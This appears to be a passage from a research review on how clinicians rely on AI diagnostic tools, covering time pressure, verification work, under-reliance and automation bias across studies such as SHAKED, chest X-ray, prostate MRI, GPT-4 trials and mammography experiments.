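Time pressure is a limit on the time available for a single decision, as when a patient is bleeding and the doctor has a minute to choose a treatment. Workload is the number of tasks in a shift, and tiredness here means the effect of the hours already worked. The three often rise together, but a doctor can be tired with little to do eleven hours into a quiet night, or fresh with a heavy workload after just arriving at a full emergency department. Extra staff would help in the second case but not the first. Experimenters mostly study time pressure because a countdown is easy to add to a screen. Hospital records more often include hours on shift or numbers of patients.

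### The cost of checking

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting an algorithm's output "verification work". If a clinician spends 90 seconds checking each of 40 outputs, this takes an hour of an eight-hour shift. Unless the tool saves an hour elsewhere or managers shorten the patient list, the clinician has an hour less for other work.

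The hour of checking per shift catches fewer errors when the tool is more accurate. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, the checks can catch up to four errors per shift, or one for every 15 minutes of checking. If only 1% are wrong, they can catch at most one error every two and a half shifts, or one for every 150 minutes of checking. An error would then have to be ten times as harmful for checking to be equally worthwhile. A clinician who stops checking a very accurate tool may therefore be making a sensible choice, although its rare errors will then go uncaught.

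The 90 seconds is an assumption, and measured times vary. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, consultations lasted 329 seconds on average without the software and 364 seconds with it. Over 40 consultations, the extra 35 seconds would add about 23 minutes. Doctors with the software also did better on the study's main measure of accuracy, and longer consultations didn't explain the improvement. In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians with the software took less than half as long per case, probably because it replaced a search through reference works. Whether a tool adds work depends largely on what the clinician would have done without it.

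### Skipping the advice or accepting it unchecked

A clinician can save time by not consulting the tool, which usually leaves correct advice unused, or by accepting its answer without checking, which usually lets wrong advice through. Both predictions follow from the assumption that people in a hurry do whatever takes the least effort, and which option is easier depends on how the tool delivers its output.

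| How the output arrives | Quickest response | Likely mistake in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician must open the tool | Leave it closed | Correct advice goes unused |
| A pop-up asks for new tests or treatment | Close it | Correct advice goes unused |
| An answer appears beside an image that the clinician must grade | Copy it | Wrong advice gets through |
| Disagreeing requires a written reason | Agree | Wrong advice gets through |

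An unrequested output therefore encourages acceptance only if accepting it takes less work than ignoring it. The paperwork example in the last row comes from Modi. When a hospital asks clinicians to explain every override but doesn't ask them to explain agreement, following the software can seem safer than trusting their own judgment.

Some tools notify clinicians automatically but show the prediction only on request. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 148 radiologists who received automatic notifications about possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They had to hover the mouse to see the prediction, so a radiologist in a hurry could still skip it.

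The clinician's seniority probably matters too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the recommendations. One senior surgeon had little confidence in them without knowing how the developers had trained the system. A surgical trainee said that in a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". These accounts describe what people expected to do, but they suggest that some staff could ignore advice from the same tool that others would trust unchecked.

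### SHAKED in a Haifa emergency department

The most direct evidence of doctors skipping AI comes from SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. It analyses emergency patients' records and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but doctors choose whether to open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation published in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, doctors in only one of two parallel emergency units could use SHAKED. The study followed 1,138 patients. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

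Use still fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that rate holds throughout the shift, a doctor who opens the software for 60% of patients at the start will open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the collapse to fatigue. Fatigue may well explain the decline within shifts, but it does not explain the decline over the month well, unless shifts grew longer or harder from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool helped with. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63), which gives some support to the idea that doctors learned where the tool helped.

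Hours on shift are also an imperfect measure of tiredness. Workload rises as patients accumulate during the day, and a doctor near the end of a shift may mostly be finishing cases in which the diagnosis is settled. Leaving SHAKED closed would not harm those patients.

Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours (p = 0.99). Consultation cycles were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The average stay was unlikely to change much even if the tool saved time. If opening it shortened a patient's stay by 20 minutes, and doctors opened it for half of their patients, the average would fall by ten minutes out of nearly five hours. Making SHAKED available did not noticeably speed up the unit, but the average stay is a poor measure of whether the advice helped the patients for whom doctors read it.

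Each group had only one unit, so any difference in staff, patients or layout could hide an effect of the tool or look like one. Syfrah reproduces a registry entry that lists the same hospital and lead researcher and classifies the study as observational, though the entry doesn't name SHAKED. Four weeks is too short to show whether use would have settled at 30%, kept falling or recovered. The study also can't rule out rare harm. It found no adverse events, but that would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 380 even if doctors had used SHAKED for all 1,138 patients, and only one unit had access.

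Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that SHAKED cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Those figures cover six months and include the children's emergency department, so they don't strictly contradict the four-week study. But the article mentions no comparison group, and the four-week study, which had one, found much smaller time savings.

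Doctors sometimes keep using an optional tool. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 28 senior hospital physicians from nine specialties tried an LLM for a month. Eighteen used it every day and five stopped after first exploring it. For most of the month the tool only retrieved documents from the patient's record, which the physicians would otherwise have had to do themselves. The comparison with SHAKED is loose because the active physicians averaged only 2.3 conversations a day, so a doctor could count as a daily user while ignoring the tool for most patients.

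### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The AI output appeared without being requested and participants had to give an answer, so copying the output was the fastest option.

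Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with an algorithm's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The algorithm was real, and its estimates were very accurate for about half of the images but often far off for the rest.

The algorithm reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% cutoff, the minimum for one common test, switched to the wrong side in agreement with the algorithm. This is automation bias, or over-reliance that shows up as errors. The algorithm led experts from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29 assessments.

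The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the algorithm was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where it could mislead must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the algorithm. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided, which would have shown how often that happens.

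These errors occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, but with such small numbers the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but they did not test the difference statistically, and the errors varied so widely within each set of 19 that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

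The evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general is better. For each assessment, the team calculated

reliance = (distance from first to final estimate) / (distance from first to final + distance from final to the algorithm's estimate)

The reliance score is 0 if the expert ignored the algorithm and 1 if the expert copied it. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). An expert who first said 20% and then saw the algorithm's 40% would typically move to about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it. Each step up in professional experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a drop in reliance about as large as the increase under the countdown.

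Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists in practice have many specimens to get through, rather than a time limit on each one. Their experiment tested time pressure with almost no workload or tiredness, and those may matter more. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The SHAKED doctors, who had to open their tool, became less likely to do so late in a shift. This does not contradict the review, because its warning applies to people who already have the output in front of them.

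### Other experiments with time limits

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found much the same pattern outside medicine. People judged faces with help from a simulated recognition system under three levels of time pressure, and they relied on the system more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, some people gave up a correct first answer. Tighter time limits did not significantly increase the number who did, but the system made only two errors at each level of time pressure, so the study was a weak test of that effect.

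In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which 316 lay people solved logic puzzles presented as prescriptions for sick aliens. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding over-relied on it more than the other groups did, and answered faster, but only when they were working against a timer. Others decided first and then saw the advice. That order can protect against wrong advice, although people who have already done the work may also pay less attention to correct advice.

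An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off every five minutes. After participants had worked with the timer, their behaviour changed little when it was removed. If clinicians are similar, habits from a rushed hour could persist into a quiet one, but a short session of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

Clinicians may be right to rely more on AI under time pressure, because haste makes their own judgment worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, junior doctors answered questions on obstetrics and gynaecology without AI assistance. They got 73.2% right with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. LLMs scored 76.9% on the untimed questions and 67.5% on the timed ones. The timed questions seem to have been harder, and adjusting for that raises the doctors' timed score to 56.5%. The LLMs' lead grew from about four percentage points to 18, or to 11 with the doctors' adjusted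 score, so doctors had more to gain from the LLMs' advice when they were hurried.

A similar calculation is possible for the pathologists. If two estimates have unrelated errors, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate way to combine them gives the algorithm a weight of roughly

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (algorithm's error)²]

If the algorithm's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried pathologist's, the best weight to put on its estimate is 0.50. Under the countdown, the pathologists' own error rose to 15.3 points, which would raise the best weight to 0.56. Their actual reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost exactly the increase the formula gives.

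This calculation applies only to the average. The pathologists would have done better to follow the algorithm closely on images where it was accurate and ignore it on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave less weight to estimates worse than their own but did not ignore them entirely.

### The timing of advice within a consultation

Clinicians may also respond differently to the same kind of message at different stages of diagnosis. *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (Born, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reviews 83 studies of software in emergency departments, much of it simpler than today's AI. It separates tools that give information before the doctor has a working diagnosis from those that give it afterwards, and alerts from tools that doctors consult themselves.

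| | Before a working diagnosis | After a working diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 6 of 18 studies found a benefit | 27 of 28, for scans and drug orders |
| Tools that doctors look up | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2, for scans |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of information doctors are handling. When a patient arrives, the doctor is taking in symptoms, vital signs and history while ruling out immediate dangers, and an alert is one more thing to process. A doctor who is unsure may still look something up, because the doctor has raised the question. Once the doctor has a working diagnosis, fewer possibilities remain, which leaves attention to spare for a warning.

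The explanation is plausible, but the early and late alerts also recommended different kinds of action. A late alert typically advised a doctor who was ordering a scan that the patient probably didn't need it, or suggested a different drug or dose. The doctor only had to change an order already on the screen. Many early alerts recommended a set of tests and treatments. Among the early alerts intended to improve adherence to guidelines, the three that succeeded each recommended a single action, such as a lactate test, while the five that failed recommended several. Simpler recommendations might therefore explain part of the apparent effect of timing.

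The studies of early and late alerts also measured different outcomes. Seven of the 12 unsuccessful early alerts were meant to change length of stay, deaths or hospital admissions, while the late alerts mostly had to change an order, which is far easier. Counting successful studies also gives a small study the same weight as a large one. The review therefore gives good reason to expect an alert about a pending order to work, but weaker evidence that doctors are generally more receptive late in a consultation.

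Late advice can fail too. MARS-ED, a Dutch trial described by ReachMD, randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which the doctor also saw a score for the risk of dying within 31 days. Doctors saw the score only after they had fully assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. They rarely changed the plan, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. Unlike a warning about a drug dose, a risk of death doesn't indicate a specific change to treatment, so doctors would have had to work out what to change.

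In *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems*, developers who shadowed clinicians at an American hospital group concluded that support should come early in the decision without slowing the work. This is compatible with Born's results if "early" means before the clinician has committed to an action, rather than when the patient arrives. The Penda officers who wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine got warnings after they had made a working diagnosis but too late to change the prescription.

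## Under-reliance: giving correct advice too little weight

A clinician who has time to read a correct prediction may still change their mind too little. Under-reliance means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, so we need a benchmark for the right weight to identify it. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, which gives the answer an ideal reasoner would reach by combining the clinician's judgment with the algorithm's output.

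### Combining two opinions

Suppose 10% of the patients sent for a certain scan have the disease. A radiologist looks at one patient's scan and puts the probability of disease at 30%, while an algorithm puts it at 80%. Both figures are above the base rate of 10%, so both are evidence of disease, and if the two opinions are independent, the combined probability is higher than either. Many people would instead settle on a figure in between, perhaps the average of 55%.

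The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1/9, the radiologist's opinion to 0.43 and the algorithm's to 4. The algorithm's evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 4 ÷ 1/9 = 36, a factor called the likelihood ratio. Applied to the radiologist's odds, it gives

combined odds = 0.43 × 36 = 15.4, or a probability of about 94%.

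A radiologist who under-relies on the algorithm uses only part of this factor. On the log scale, with w as the weight,

log(combined odds) = log(radiologist's odds) + w × log(36).

The radiologist's estimate stays at 30% if w is 0 and rises to 94% if w is 1. If w is 0.5, the factor of 36 shrinks to its square root, 6, and the estimate rises to 72%. A radiologist who settles on the average, 55%, gives the algorithm a weight of only about 0.3.

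The figure of 94% is usually too high because the radiologist's and the algorithm's opinions are based on the same image. Suppose both opinions take into account a faint shadow that triples the odds of disease. Multiplying the two opinions counts the shadow twice, and removing the extra factor of three lowers the probability to 84%. If the algorithm had used everything the radiologist saw, the right answer would be the algorithm's 80%.

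Many experiments record only a yes or no answer, so they can't measure how much weight clinicians give to advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the definition these experiments commonly use, in which under-reliance is rejecting correct advice and over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice. Results under this definition can differ from the benchmark. A radiologist who moves from 30% to 55% now thinks disease more likely than not, so counts as accepting the advice, despite giving it less than a third of its proper weight. A radiologist who started at 2% and gave the advice full weight would reach only 42%, which is still a no. If that patient turned out to have the disease, the experiment would record under-reliance even though the radiologist had combined the opinions perfectly.

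### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the weights directly. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. In different experimental conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an algorithm's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used.

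Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the algorithm. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In the reference answer, a finding counted as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

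The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. When radiologists saw the predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the algorithm's. Yet on average their estimates were no closer to the reference answer, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

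Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the algorithm was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation with a weight for each source:

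log(final odds) = b × log(algorithm's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, provided that the likelihood ratio includes only what the algorithm adds to the radiologist's knowledge. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm far less weight than their own reading. With these weights, the radiologist in the example above would arrive at about 55% instead of 94%.

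Underweighting can't explain the harm. A radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but too little, still improves it and at worst makes the same decision as before. The radiologists' second error was to treat the algorithm's prediction as independent of their own judgment. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the algorithm gives 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for disease. But if the radiologist has already seen a conspicuous shadow, and the algorithm usually scores such shadows much higher, 30% is a reason to doubt that the shadow means disease. When the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

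To check this, the team sorted the assessments by how ignoring the shared evidence should affect them. Error here is the difference between the radiologist's probability and the reference answer, which is either 0% or 100%.

| Predicted effect of treating the opinions as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
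| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.2 points, or practically zero. Simply telling radiologists to trust the algorithm more might therefore backfire, because they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted. This is also why the team simulated assigning each case to either a radiologist or the algorithm.

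The finding that radiologists underweight the algorithm is more certain than the exact figure of 0.26. When the equation accounted for the shared evidence and the patient's other findings, b was 0.53, but that version fitted much worse. The radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the predictions. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the underweighting, because cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the images. But the algorithm dates from 2019, and "accuracy" here means agreement with five specialists, who can be wrong.

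### Comparing the cost with that of over-reliance

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that ignoring correct advice reduced diagnostic performance more than following incorrect advice did. In the study, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction alone, and once with the prediction plus marks on the image. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the result may apply less to experienced radiologists.

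This doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse at recognising good advice than bad. An accurate algorithm gives far more good advice than bad, so clinicians have more chances to ignore good advice. In the counting example at the start of the report, the algorithm could correct the clinician in 20 cases and mislead them in five. A clinician who rejects a quarter of the useful corrections gets five cases wrong as a result, as many as one who accepts all the misleading advice.

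In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 clinicians read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. The clinicians answered first, then saw simulated AI advice that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final answer. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). Errors from ignoring correct advice were more common than errors from following wrong advice.

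Even a more accurate algorithm can be wrong in many disagreements, so keeping one's own answer 72% of the time is less stubborn than the figure implies. If a clinician is right in 75% of yes-or-no cases and the algorithm in 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the algorithm is right in only 57% of their disagreements. The differences between the experiments are more informative. Radiologists reading knee scans changed their answer in 13% of disagreements, while orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays did so in 44%, even though the simulated AI in the spinal experiment was less accurate than the average participant. Only seven specialists took part in that experiment, but the comparison suggests that how much clinicians defer may depend little on the accuracy of the advice.

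Other researchers consider over-reliance the bigger problem. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes it as the most common error in empirical studies of people working with AI. That claim covers studies of many kinds of decisions, often with lay participants. It is also about how often studies find each error, whereas Gaube and colleagues compared the damage each error does.

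### The prostate MRI study

If clinicians under-rely because they don't know how good the algorithm is, showing them its record should help. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), with eight radiologists looking for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, saw the algorithm's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, they saw how accurate they, the algorithm and the two together had been, and had to answer a question to show they had read the figures. They then diagnosed 100 cases with the algorithm's answer visible from the start.

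| Share of cases correct | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 cases | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second round, 100 cases | not tested | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 cases used in both rounds | 62.5% | 65.7%, then 64.7% | 70.0% |

The last row, which gives the fairest comparison, shows no improvement after the feedback. Radiologists agreed with the algorithm slightly more often in the second round (78.4% versus 75.5%), but the study introduced the feedback and the earlier display of the algorithm's answer together, so it can't separate their effects.

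In the first round, the algorithm's answer differed from each radiologist's in about 23 of the 75 cases, and the radiologist switched to the algorithm's answer in 20.4% of these. In the 18 or so cases where radiologists kept their own answer, they were right only 44.4% of the time. This is under-reliance, but its effect was small. If they had switched every time, they would have been right in about ten of those 18 cases instead of eight.

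The feedback was also rather weak evidence. On average, it showed a radiologist that the algorithm had got 52 of 75 cases right and the radiologist 47. That lead is a reason to take the algorithm seriously, but it is little help in deciding which disagreements to give way on. The radiologists did know things that the algorithm missed. A majority vote of all eight, each using the algorithm, was right in 73.3% of the first-round cases, better than the algorithm alone, though it had no such advantage in the second round.

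### The 2024 GPT-4 trial and its successors

The best-known result on doctors and LLMs is from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and the doctors who could use it scored 76%. Many of these doctors may never have received the advice that scored 92%, so the trial is not clear evidence of doctors ignoring good advice, although commentators often cite it as such. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the tool, but they typed their own questions, whereas the researchers had refined their GPT-4 prompt over several attempts. Only 16% of the participants used such models weekly.

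The scoring may also have widened the gap. Doctors earned points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, as well as for the diagnosis itself, and a language model can produce such lists quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the explanations offered for its result, including poor prompting and doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

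Several of the same researchers then tried to remove the prompting problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The system analysed the case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. The trial used the same cases and scoring scheme as the 2024 trial. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted GPT-4, and 85% when GPT-4 went first. GPT-4 alone scored 87%. Assistance thus closed more than half of the gap between conventional resources and GPT-4 alone when doctors answered first, and most of it when GPT-4 went first, compared with a ninth in 2024.

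Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned tool. That is plausible, as GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, but the doctors had also changed. In the new trial, 39% used generative AI at least weekly. The 75% comes from the answer-first group's own initial answers, so their rise to 82% includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again. This doesn't affect the group that saw GPT-4's analysis first.

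The order also affected GPT-4's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already received them, and in 3% when it had not. A second opinion that copies the first adds little evidence, so a doctor who gave it full weight would make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted a shadow twice.

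*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomised 92 doctors and studied decisions about treatment and testing instead of diagnosis. As noted earlier, the assisted doctors nearly matched GPT-4. In ALLIANCE, the rheumatology trial, assistance brought no gain, but the software alone did no better than the doctors using it. The later trials suggest that the large loss in 2024 was not inevitable when doctors work with LLMs. However, they all used written cases, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so they can't show how much of a newer model's advantage doctors would use.

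### Why clinicians hold back

One common explanation is that the output is opaque. To combine an algorithm's "80%" with their own reading, radiologists need to know whether both are based on the same shadow, and the number alone doesn't show this. Gaube and colleagues found that marks on the image reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. But the algorithm in the prostate study also outlined suspicious areas, and its users still under-relied on it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* reports that research on explanations for clinicians has had mixed results, and that a model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction.

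Clinicians may also give correct advice too little weight because they are confident in their own reading. Cabitza and colleagues call the tendency to stick with a first answer self-anchoring, and in all of their experiments clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists and compared each one's average confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better gained more from the algorithm. A match one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain of 0.52 points across the 15 findings Martin examined. This is only an association, and it lost statistical significance in several alternative analyses.

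Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Gaube and colleagues found that people ignored correct advice more when they were very uncertain. Perhaps hard cases cause both the uncertainty and the disagreement. An uncertain reader may also doubt everything, including the algorithm. Fear of missing a finding doesn't fit well either, because radiologists in the X-ray experiment lowered their estimates when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent.

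Clinicians may also distrust an algorithm after one bad error. Agarwal and colleagues compare their result to algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. A single error should usually matter little. If an algorithm has been right in 90 of 100 cases, one more mistake lowers its record from 90% to 89%. An error should matter more if it reveals that the algorithm fails on a whole class of cases, such as every scan from a new machine.

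There is little evidence that this drives under-reliance among clinicians. The prostate radiologists learned that the algorithm had been wrong in almost a third of cases, and afterwards agreed with it slightly more. But a percentage may be less memorable than one missed cancer, and none of these studies tested the effect of a single striking error.

### When a low weight is reasonable

The benchmark assumes that the algorithm's 80% figure is accurate, which may be false in a particular hospital. The prostate algorithm had an AUC of 0.910 on its training cases but only 0.730 and 0.790 on the two sets of test cases. A radiologist who weighted its advice according to the training figure would have relied on it too much.

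Suppose that at one hospital, only 40% of the patients whom the algorithm scores at 80% actually have the disease. The odds of disease are then 0.67 instead of 4, and with a base rate of 10% the likelihood ratio is 6 instead of 36. Combining this ratio with the radiologist's 30%, again assuming independence, gives 72%. The radiologist who gave the algorithm half weight reached the same answer, so that radiologist would be weighting the algorithm correctly for this hospital, despite seeming to under-rely on it by the developer's figures.

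This defence holds only until someone checks the scores against local patients' outcomes. If 16 of the first 20 local patients with a score of about 80% turn out to have the disease, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 56% to 94%, which makes 40% implausible. The defence is also weaker for the X-ray experiment, because its participants had read about the algorithm's performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate. The participants had no record of its accuracy on the study's own patients, so some discount was reasonable, but a weight of 0.26 still seems low.

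In routine care, clinicians may be cautious about AI advice at first and accept more of it later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* tracked radiologists' use of an algorithm that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Some radiologists still rejected about half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

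Rejecting 30% of the flags may not have been too much. Published algorithms for this task have an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If one scan in ten shows a clot, almost six in ten flags from such an algorithm would be false, so radiologists who rejected only 30% would be accepting too many. The algorithm in this hospital system may well have been more accurate.

Radiologists with very different habits can also reject flags at similar rates. One group moved the mouse over only 8% of alerts and another over 45%, yet both agreed with 81% of the flags. Radiologists in between agreed with 91%. The first group may have been ignoring the algorithm, and the second may have been checking it carefully. To find out which group under-relied on it, the hospital would have to check how many of the flags each group rejected were real clots.

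## Over-reliance: accepting wrong advice

A radiologist who accepts nearly every flag may be over-relying on the algorithm, which means giving its output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers call over-reliance that leads to errors automation bias, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on the software's wrong advice, for example by reporting a tumour where it marked harmless tissue. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by missing a tumour it left unmarked.

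*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example of commission. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless variant. Inexperienced readers judged the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

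AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that many of them stopped searching early rather than saw the cancer and dismissed it.

Errors of omission are harder to detect in a study because the clinician and the software may not visibly disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour from the start, nobody can tell whether the software influenced the radiologist.

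### Anchoring and justified deference

Anchoring is a pull toward a number that one has just seen, even if the number is meaningless. A radiologist would show anchoring if a random "80%" on the screen moved their estimate from 30% to 45%. A radiologist who changed a diagnosis because they believed software is rarely wrong would show automation bias, which the word "cancer" could trigger as well as a number could.

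Diagnostic software usually supplies a number that carries the authority of a machine, so researchers have to vary the source to separate the effects of the two. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some of what studies call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept bad advice.

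Following wrong advice can also result from a good policy. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a clinician alone is right in 85.

| | Clinician alone is right | Clinician alone is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 81 | 14 | 95 |
| Tool is wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A clinician who always follows the tool makes five errors instead of 15. The clinician would have been right alone in four of those five cases, so an experiment would count the four as over-reliance. But the clinician and the tool disagree in 18 cases, and the tool is right in 14 of them. Unless the clinician can tell which four are the exceptions, following the tool every time produces the fewest errors. It becomes over-reliance if the clinician could have recognised some of the four, for example because a tumour was obvious on the image, and did not look. Counting errors also treats them all as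 equally bad. If the four errors the tool introduced were missed cancers and the 14 it prevented were false alarms, always following it could do more harm than good.

Some recorded over-reliance also comes from errors in the labels used to score participants. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) replaced the original labels for 27 images with an independent reading by radiologists, and the measured rate of over-reliance fell from 11.4% to 7.8% because some participants had been marked down for accepting correct advice.

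### The mammogram experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

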